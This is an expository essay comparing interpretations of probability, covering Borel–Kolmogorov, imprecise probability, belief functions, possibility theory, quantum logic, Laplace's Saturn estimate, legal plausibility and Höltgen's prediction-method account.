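Both regions shrink to the same line, which mathematicians call the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. In *Paradoxes of Probability Theory*, Jaynes reports watching competent probabilists argue over which answer was correct, and says that "great circle" is ambiguous until we specify the limit. *A resolution of the Borel-Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (2025) also treats the paradox as a problem about knowledge, because the axioms alone do not determine the probabilities.

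Kolmogorov's solution was to define the probability given a condition only relative to a way of dividing up all the possibilities, such as into circles of latitude. As Easwaran explains in *Partition-Sensitivity for Conditional Probabilities*, Popper and de Finetti belong to a rival family that gives a value to every pair of events without such a division. Easwaran defends Kolmogorov's approach by arguing that any real context supplies a natural division. This seems right for the globe. If an instrument reports latitude to the nearest thousandth of a degree, a reading of 0 means that the point is in a thin band around the equator, so the answer is 1/3.

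The two families do not correspond to the readings. Popper interpreted probability as a physical tendency and de Finetti thought it was nothing but belief, yet they belong to the same family, while Jaynes is closer to Kolmogorov. The frequency reading sometimes gives a value for a probability conditional on something with probability 0, without any extra axiom. For example, perfect squares have a limiting frequency of 0 among the whole numbers in their usual order, but every second square is even, so the frequency of even numbers among the squares is 1/2.

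### Is one number enough?

Keynes held that some probabilities have no number. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black, he thought, rain may be neither more probable than no rain, nor less probable, nor equally probable. Cox allowed rough estimates, but he and Jaynes both built their theories on a single number for each statement.

Supporters of imprecise probability use a set of probability functions instead. For the sixty-year-old patient with a cough, for whom no statistics exist, a doctor might say only that the probability of illness before the test is between 1% and 10%. A positive result raises the lower bound to 15% and the upper bound to 0.09/0.135, or 67%.

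Each function in the set obeys all the usual rules, but the lowest values across the set do not. Before the test, the lowest probabilities of illness and health are 1% and 90%, which add up to 91%, not 100%. The doctor would pay up to 1 cent for a one-dollar ticket on the illness, would sell one only for 10 cents or more, and would refuse to trade at prices in between. This breaks de Finetti's single-price requirement but doesn't expose the doctor to a Dutch book, because someone with an ordinary credence of 5% would consider all of these trades fair or better. So the finite Dutch book argument supports the usual rules only for people willing to name a single price.

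A range of starting probabilities can be too wide for evidence to narrow. Suppose a doctor who knows nothing allows every starting probability between 0 and 1. A starting value of one in a billion rises to only about 6 in a million after three positive tests, and smaller starting values end up lower still. After any number of tests, the range is still everything between 0 and 1, so the doctor never learns anything. To avoid that, the doctor has to exclude some starting values, which raises the old question of what justifies the choice.

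### Belief functions

Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed a theory that replaces a statement's single probability with two numbers, called belief and plausibility. (Jaynes used "plausibility" for something else.) Suppose a witness tells the court that Alice or the Knave took the tarts. The witness is reliable with probability 0.6, and otherwise the testimony gives no information. Belief in a statement is the probability that the evidence proves it, and its plausibility is the probability that the evidence does not refute it.

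| Statement | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0 | 1 |
| The Knave | 0 | 1 |
| No one | 0 | 0.4 |
| Alice or the Knave | 0.6 | 1 |

Belief does not obey the sum rule, since 0 + 0 is not 0.6. Suppose a second, independent witness, reliable with probability 0.5, says that it was Alice or no one. The probability that both witnesses are reliable is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If they are, it was Alice, so belief in Alice rises from 0 to 0.3.

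The calculation uses ordinary probabilities throughout, for the reliability of the witnesses. Beliefs don't add up because they measure proof, and evidence can prove "Alice or the Knave" without proving either of them. Someone who treats a belief of 0 as a credence of 0, and offers odds against Alice on that basis, has misunderstood the number. This also explains the lopsided numbers for such a witness that caused trouble for Knuth's argument, because when a number measures proof, its value for an "or" need not depend on its values for the parts.

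### "And" as the smaller number

Possibility theory starts from how freely the evidence allows each alternative, and gives at least one of them the full value of 1. Suppose that Alice gets 1, the Knave 0.7 and no one 0.2. The possibility of an "or" is the larger of the two numbers, since "the Knave or no one" is as possible as the Knave. The *necessity* of a statement is 1 minus the possibility of its denial, as Jah (2026), in *The Geometry of Knowing*, sets out. For instance:

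- "Alice or the Knave" has necessity 1 − 0.2 = 0.8;
- "Alice or no one" has necessity 1 − 0.7 = 0.3;
- "Alice", which is what the first two statements jointly imply, has necessity 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, the smaller of the other two.

Taking the larger value for "or" leads to taking the smaller value for "and", the rule that Dubois and Prade used against Cox. Under this rule, if one part of a conjunction has 0.3, raising the other from 0.5 to 0.6 makes no difference. Cox's smoothness assumption excludes the rule, but Van Horn shows, with weaker assumptions, that we need only assume strict increase, meaning that a conjunction becomes more credible whenever one of its parts does and the other stays the same.

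Necessity also breaks Cox's first axiom, that the number for a statement determines the number for its denial. "The Knave" and "no one" both have necessity 0, but their denials have necessity 0.3 and 0.8. A possibility theorist therefore needs both possibility and necessity, which Jah treats as the upper and lower limits of a set of probabilities.

Jah describes how evidence might narrow this set until only one ordinary probability remains. That can happen only when the evidence makes a statement certainly true or certainly false. Either a statement or its denial always has possibility 1, so the range of probabilities for any statement includes 0 or 1 and can never shrink to a single value such as 15%. Possibility theory is useful for describing how much the evidence leaves open, but it is a poor replacement for the probability of a radioactive decay.

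### Statements that do not follow ordinary logic

None of these theories changes the logic of the statements, but in quantum mechanics even that logic is open to question. An electron's spin is always up or down when measured vertically and always left or right when measured horizontally, but no electron can be in a state that makes both "up" and "right" certain.

Some physicists and philosophers represent such statements as lines through the centre of a plane. "Up" and "down" are lines at right angles, and "left" and "right" are another such pair, at 45 degrees to the first. "And" is the overlap of two lines, and "or" is the smallest region containing both. Two different lines overlap only at the centre, which represents the contradiction, and their "or" is the whole plane.

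Suppose an electron is certain to be up. Cox's derivation of the sum rule used the fact that the probabilities of "A and B" and "A and not B" add up to the probability of A. If A is "up" and B is "right", both conjunctions are contradictions with probability 0, but "up" has probability 1. The sum fails because the logic of these lines, unlike ordinary logic, does not allow us to split A into "A and B" and "A and not B".

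Knuth stated that the general sum rule holds for all lattices, but this example shows a problem with that claim. The "or" of two different lines is the whole plane and the "and" is the contradiction, so the rule would require the two lines' probabilities to add up to 1. This would apply to "up" and "right", "up" and "left", and "left" and "right", so each would have probability 1/2 and no electron could ever be certain to be up. For quantum mechanics, Knuth and his colleagues instead use a lattice of experimental set-ups, with pairs of numbers rather than single numbers.

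*Natural information measures in Cox' approach for contextual probabilistic theories* (Holik, Plastino and Sáenz, 2018) keeps the addition rule only for lines at right angles, which a single experiment can tell apart. A quantum state then gives a separate ordinary probability distribution for each experiment, and no single distribution covers them all. The paper quotes Richard Feynman, who held that quantum mechanics leaves the concept of probability unaltered but radically changes the method of calculating it. The change is in the structure to which we assign probabilities, and it arises whether we regard them as credences or as propensities. We can also avoid it by keeping ordinary logic and making the experiment part of the condition, as in "up, given a vertical measurement". Popper's reading suits this approach because he already attached probabilities to whole experimental set-ups.

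Some logics drop the law of excluded middle, by which "A or not A" is always true. The philosopher Mark Colyvan argued in 2004 that Cox's theorem assumes classical logic, and therefore cannot show that probability is the only coherent way to handle uncertainty in every subject. Vague statements are an obvious difficulty, since someone with slightly raised blood pressure may be neither clearly ill nor clearly well. Colyvan's argument counts against the claim that any rational treatment of uncertainty must follow Cox's rules, but it does not damage the theorem itself. Jaynes's robot did not handle vague statements, and we can often replace one with a definite statement, such as "the doctor will prescribe a drug".

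Suppose we count a mathematical statement as true only if someone proves it, and its denial as true only if someone refutes it. If a conjecture A has probability 0.3 of being proved by next year, 0.2 of being refuted and 0.5 of remaining open, then A has probability 0.3, "not A" has 0.2 and "A or not A" has 0.5. The sum rule still holds, but the probabilities of A and "not A" no longer add up to 1, and one does not determine the other. Tickets that pay 1 on a proof and on a refutation would reasonably cost 0.3 and 0.2. Nobody could make a Dutch book by buying both for 0.5, because the conjecture might remain open and then neither ticket would pay.

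Dempster and Shafer's theory would give the same numbers, with a belief of 0.3 in the conjecture and 0.2 in its denial. We can either keep ordinary logic and say that the numbers measure the chance of proof, or keep ordinary probability and say that truth means proof. In this case, whether the meaning or the structure has changed depends on how we describe it.

The table compares the readings on all four disputes, with limiting frequency included for comparison.

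| Reading | Countable additivity | Condition with probability 0 | One number per statement | Ordinary logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of belief | De Finetti rejects it; Howson requires a weaker rule | De Finetti allows a value for every possible condition | Yes, if people name one price for buying and selling | Assumed, but bets can follow other logics |
| Reasonable expectation | Cox's axioms leave it open | Cox's product rule leaves the value open | Assumed | Assumed |
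| Plausibility | Holds for limits of finite cases | Has a value once we specify a limit | Required | Assumed |
| Degree of implication | Knuth and Skilling's rules leave it open | No value in Knuth and Skilling's ratio | Keynes denies it; Knuth and Skilling assume it | Knuth and Skilling do without "not" |
| Propensity | Doubts about credences do not carry over | Popper's axioms allow a value but do not fix it | Yes | Fits if the experiment is part of the condition |
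| Limiting frequency | Can fail | Has a value if the condition keeps recurring and the limit exists | Yes, where a limit exists | Holds within a single experiment |

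## If the rules stay the same, what does the choice of reading change?

Two readings can share every rule and still give the same event different numbers, because they measure different things.

### Two coins in a bag

Suppose a bag holds two coins that look alike, one with a propensity of 0.9 to land heads and the other with a propensity of 0.1. Someone takes out a coin without looking and is about to toss it.

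Jaynes's robot has no reason to favour either coin, so it gives heads a plausibility of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, although it knows that neither coin has a propensity of 0.5. If the coin lands heads, Bayes' theorem raises the probability that it is the 0.9 coin from 0.5 to 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. The plausibility of heads on the next toss is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which again is not the propensity of either coin. The coin's propensity stays the same because landing heads does not change the coin.

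The tosses are independent under the propensity reading but not under the plausibility reading. One toss has no effect on the next, so the coin's propensity to land heads twice is either 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 or 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, depending on its bias. For the robot, the first toss is evidence about the second, so the plausibility of two heads is 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41.

A propensity theorist can also arrive at 0.5, by considering the whole procedure of taking a coin from the bag and tossing it. Once someone takes out a coin, the propensity for heads becomes 0.9 or 0.1, while the plausibility stays at 0.5 until we learn more. The two readings give different probabilities when something has already happened and we don't know what.

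Suppose a friend gives the untossed coin a 0.7 probability of landing heads. Our reading of probability determines whether this is a mistake and how we could show it.

- For de Finetti, it need not be one. The friend may have a hunch, to degree 0.75, that this is the 0.9 coin, and 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. We could show an error only by finding that the friend's prices clash, for example if they accepted the two propensities but priced heads at 0.95.
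- For Cox and Jaynes, it is a mistake if the friend has no information that favours one coin. We can show this by swapping the coins' names, but not by tossing the coin. Jaynes compared checking such a probability by experiment to testing a boy's love for his dog by doing experiments on the dog.
- For Knuth and Skilling, the answer follows by calculation once we have chosen the starting numbers, so we can show an error by checking the arithmetic.
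- For Popper, 0.7 is wrong as a propensity of either coin, and everyone could be wrong about a propensity, including the person who made the coins. A thousand tosses would show it, with about 900 heads or about 100.

### An atom, a crime, a planet and a digit of pi

The choice of reading also affects which statements can have a probability. The table compares four statements: that a particular radium atom will decay within a year, that the butler killed the colonel last night, that Saturn's mass lies in a certain range, and that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi is 7.

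| Reading | Atom | Past crime | Saturn's mass | Digit of pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of belief | Any coherent value | Any coherent value | Any coherent value | 0 or 1 |
| Reasonable expectation, plausibility | About 0.0004, given the known decay rate | Depends on the evidence | Depends on the measurements and the starting values | 0 or 1, given the definition of pi |
| Degree of implication | The same, given the same premises | Depends on the premises | Depends on the premises | 0 or 1 |
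| Propensity | About 0.0004, if the decay has no hidden cause | 0 or 1 now | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1, if it has one |
| Limiting frequency | None for one atom | None | None | None |

In the early nineteenth century, Laplace estimated Saturn's mass as 1/3,512 of the Sun's and put the odds at 11,000 to 1 that this was correct to within 1%. The modern figure, about 1/3,498, is within that range. *laplace bayesianista and mass of saturn* (2013) reports that he used Bayes' theorem. Von Mises could not have given these odds, because there is only one Saturn and its mass does not vary from trial to trial. He could only have discussed how often astronomers' measurements are wrong by a given amount.

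The digit of pi is harder for everyone because nobody has calculated it, yet the rules still allow only a probability of 0 or 1, as they did for the trillionth digit. This is awkward for Cox, who relied on Hardy's unsolved problem about sums of cubes. The usual axioms for whole numbers may well settle that problem too, and then his own rule would allow only 0 or 1. Jaynes wrote that we don't need probability theory when we can solve a problem by deduction, but that doesn't much help someone who cannot carry out the deduction.

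Frequencies do not help either, although about a tenth of the digits of pi calculated so far are 7s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Alonzo Church made von Mises's definition of a kollektiv precise by allowing any selection rule that a computer could follow. A computer could calculate the digits and select only the positions that hold a 7. The frequency of 7s there is 1, so the digits of pi are not a kollektiv.

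### Constants, hypotheses and starting values

Statisticians face the same problem with any fixed quantity they estimate as with Saturn's mass. In an 1815 memoir, Laplace insisted that besides finding the best average of the observations, we must estimate the probability that its error lies within given limits. Statisticians who read probability as frequency or propensity take this to mean how often the method's error falls within those limits. Bayesian statisticians take it as the probability, given these observations, that the quantity itself lies within those limits of the average.

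A method's overall success rate can differ from its success rate for the readings we actually got. Suppose a faulty scale is always wrong by exactly 1 gram, half the time too high and half the time too low, and we weigh a coin twice. If the readings differ, we take the value halfway between them, which is always right. If they agree, we add 1 gram to the reading, which is right half the time. The readings differ half the time, so the method succeeds 75% of the time.

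But if the readings are 10 and 12 grams, the coin certainly weighs 11 grams. If both are 10, it could weigh 9 or 11. A Bayesian who had no reason to favour either weight beforehand would be 100% sure of the weight in the first case and give each weight 50% in the second, and would never say 75%. A frequency theorist can also get 50% by counting only the pairs of readings that agree, but has to choose to count that way.

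Suppose we also know that the mint makes ten 11-gram coins for every 9-gram one. If someone picked our coin at random from the mint's output, then after two measurements of 10 grams, the probability that it weighs 11 grams is 10/11 under any interpretation. If the ten-to-one figure is only a coin dealer's hunch, a subjectivist can still use it, but a frequency theorist has to leave it out.

The same goes for hypotheses. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1902), the English edition of a book first published in 1814, Laplace counted 43 rotations and orbits in the solar system that all run in the same direction, and gave odds of more than 4,000,000,000,000 to 1 that this was not due to chance. The figure matches 2⁴², about 4.4 trillion, since 43 tosses of a fair coin all come out the same once in 2⁴² attempts on average. A frequency theorist can accept 1 in 2⁴² as the probability of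 the evidence if chance alone were at work, and reject chance because that probability is so small. Turning that probability into odds on a common cause also requires starting odds. Someone who started out thinking a common cause a trillion times less probable than chance would end up at only about 4 to 1 in its favour, even if such a cause guaranteed that the directions would agree.

Subjectivists can take their starting values from opinion, and Jaynes from symmetry or maximum entropy, but a propensity theorist can get them only from a physical process, such as the draw from the bag. If a stranger hands us one of the two coins, we can still say how each coin would behave, but we have no physical probability that ours is the 0.9 coin.

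Physics experiments have tested some symmetry arguments. If two particles can each be in one of two states, and we treat all the arrangements as equally probable, the probabilities we calculate depend on what we count as an arrangement.

| What we count | Arrangements | Probability that both are in the same state | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which particle is in which state | 4 | 1/2 | No known particles |
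| Only how many are in each state | 3 | 2/3 | Photons |
| The same, with at most one in each state | 1 | 0 | Electrons |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nobody could have worked out in advance which count applies to which particle. If the probabilities are propensities, a physicist who used 1/2 for photons was wrong, and experiments showed it. Jaynes could say that 1/2 was the correct plausibility on the information available, and that the experiments supplied new information. That is consistent, but it means that no experiment could be evidence against his symmetry argument itself, only against the information used in it.

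The philosopher Clark Glymour thinks that both frequentists and subjectivists confuse the content of a claim with its justification. When frequentists state a probability, they are often making a vague claim about actual frequencies. That claim is objective, but parts of it may rest only on their own opinion. Subjectivists acknowledge the opinion but no longer make a claim about frequencies. In the weighing example, the 75% is a testable claim about the method, but the statistician has to defend counting all pairs of readings rather than only those that agree.

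### Plausibility in court

Lawyers and statisticians disagree about whether proving a past crime in court is a matter of probability. The legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo say that judges and juries assess "relative plausibility" by comparing the two sides' explanations and deciding whether one is sufficiently more plausible to meet the standard of proof. On this view, plausibility depends on how simple and coherent an explanation is, how much of the evidence it covers and how well it fits with what we already know. Allen and Pardo object that the numbers in a probabilistic account are "literally just made up by the decision maker".

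Lazic (2026), in *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism*, argues that the two theories answer different questions. Lazic borrows a distinction from David Marr, a scientist who studied vision, between what task a system performs and how it performs it. If a machine receives 5, 6, 1, 8, 3 and returns 1, 3, 5, 6, 8, its task is sorting, and it might do this by any of several procedures. On this view, relative plausibility describes the task of a court, and probability supplies a procedure. If plausibilities satisfy Cox's requirements, they are probabilities on some scale, and the relative plausibility of two explanations is their odds:

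odds given the evidence = (probability of the evidence on the prosecution's explanation / its probability on the defence's) × odds beforehand.

If the evidence is 20 times as probable on the prosecution's explanation as on the alternative, and the odds on the prosecution's explanation were 1 to 4 beforehand, they become 5 to 1.

Lazic is right that we cannot refute this argument by observing that jurors don't do sums, since nobody claims they do. But the argument relies on Cox's theorem, and Allen and Pardo can reject the theorem's premises, including the premise that a single number can express the plausibility of an explanation.

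The theories can also support different verdicts. Lazic says that the two sides' explanations must exclude each other but need not cover every possibility. Suppose the prosecution's explanation has probability 0.10, the defence's has 0.01, and possibilities that neither side has suggested have the remaining 0.89. The prosecution's explanation is ten times as probable as the defence's, but it is still probably false. A court that only compares the two explanations might convict, while one that asks how probable guilt is would not. Writing relative plausibility as odds does not remove this difference.

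In a well-known puzzle that raises a similar problem, a plaintiff in a civil case has to prove two independent claims, each with probability 0.7. Each claim is more probable than not, but the probability that both are true is only 0.49. Lazic first makes the good point that the law requires each claim to meet the standard separately and that probability theory cannot determine what the law should require. Lazic also says that the puzzle disappears if we compare odds, since (0.7/0.3) × (0.7/0.3) is about 5.4 in the plaintiff's favour. But 5.4 is 0.49/0.09, which compares both claims being true with both being false. It leaves out the 0.42 probability that exactly one is true, which may be the defendant's position.

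Lazic also proposes ways to include the qualities that Allen and Pardo care about. When important evidence is missing, such as the victim's body, we could raise the ratio for the rest of the evidence to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 1/2, for example, would reduce a ratio of 100 to 10. This may be sensible caution, but it departs from the product rule, which was the reason for preferring probability. To stay within the rules, we would have to assign a probability to the victim being alive.

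The five readings bear on this dispute because a trial concerns an event that has already happened. A propensity now would be 0 or 1, and a frequency describes a class of cases, not the defendant. A juror's credence is at least about this defendant, but a defendant can reasonably demand more than coherence from the jury. The law seems to require the probability that the evidence supports, which is closest to Cox's and Keynes's readings. Jurors who disagree about what the evidence supports are then no better off than the two detectives who disagreed about the strength of their evidence.

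### One concept or several?

Hájek ends his survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy by betting that physical, evidential and personal notions of probability will all survive, with many connections between them. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) likewise calls the search for a single meaning unprofitable.

The example of the two coins is a good argument for this pluralism. We need the propensities 0.9 and 0.1 to work out that heads has plausibility 0.5, so neither notion can replace the other. The philosopher Timothy Williamson observes that a proposed law of nature may be improbable on present evidence even though its objective chance of being true is 1.

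Pluralists have to be careful about mixing the notions. The product 0.5 × 0.9, for example, seems to multiply a degree of plausibility by a propensity. It makes sense because the Principal Principle first turns the propensity into a credence. Without some such principle, we would have no justification for putting both numbers into the same formula.

Two proposals from September 2026 aim at a single account of probability. In one, Vervoort, who restricts probability to repeatable events, suggests the word "likelihood" for everyday remarks about whether a certain person will do a certain thing. But a juror or bookmaker who followed this advice would still assign numbers to single events and have good reasons to make them obey the sum and product rules. Renaming these numbers would still leave two concepts. Statisticians also already use "likelihood" to mean the probability of the data given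 a hypothesis.

In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Benedikt Höltgen argues that every probability is the output of a prediction method. We decide which features of a situation to take into account, then use a model to turn them into a number. A forecaster feeds measurements of temperature and pressure into a computer. A gambler ignores the table and the croupier, notes that the die is symmetrical, and divides one by six. Doctors told the actress Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably from statistics on women with the same genetic mutation. Höltgen thinks the 87% was her own risk, but only relative to the doctors' method.

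On this account, such numbers are useful when they are calibrated in a broad sense, meaning that the predictions for a set of events add up to the number of those events that happen. Suppose carrying an umbrella on a dry day causes you 1 unit of annoyance, and getting wet causes 3. If the forecast is 30% on each of 100 days and it rains on 30 of them, always carrying the umbrella causes 70 units and never carrying it causes 90. With forecasts of 20% and 20 wet days, the totals are 80 and 60. You can therefore choose the better policy without knowing which days will be wet.

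Höltgen's account handles the two coins well. Over 1,000 draws, someone who always says 0.5 predicts 500 heads. Someone who can tell the coins apart by touch says 0.9 about half the time and 0.1 the other half, and so predicts about 450 + 50 = 500 heads. Both are calibrated, but the second person can bet much more profitably. Höltgen concludes that there is no true probability to discover, only methods that suit different purposes. The account also allows a probability of 1/10 for the uncalculated digit of pi. The method behind it uses only the fact that there are ten digits, not the definition of pi, and we can expect it to be calibrated over many positions.

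The account is less helpful when there is no large set of events. Höltgen admits that someone who faces only a few grave decisions, such as a choice of cancer treatment, can hardly expect to be calibrated over them. A court system could check whether its judgments of guilt are calibrated over thousands of trials, but that would not tell a particular defendant whether the jury had weighed the evidence properly.

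Past calibration doesn't guarantee future calibration. Höltgen proves that if a method's predictions are too high by 0.2 on average over a whole population of cases, the average error would look smaller than 0.05 in fewer than 0.4% of the possible samples of 500. This helps only if the cases we have seen are a fair sample of a population that includes the future ones, and justifying that assumption is Hume's problem of induction.

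Höltgen's denial of true probabilities is most convincing for gambling. In the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted roulette better than the equal probabilities casinos rely on, so the probabilities depended on what the gambler measured. The denial is less convincing for radium, where no extra measurement has improved on the forecast that an undisturbed atom has a probability of about 0.0004 of decaying in a year. Höltgen takes no position on whether the world is deterministic, and the account works either way. But a propensity theorist can explain why nobody has found a better forecasting method for radium, which an account that mentions only methods cannot do.
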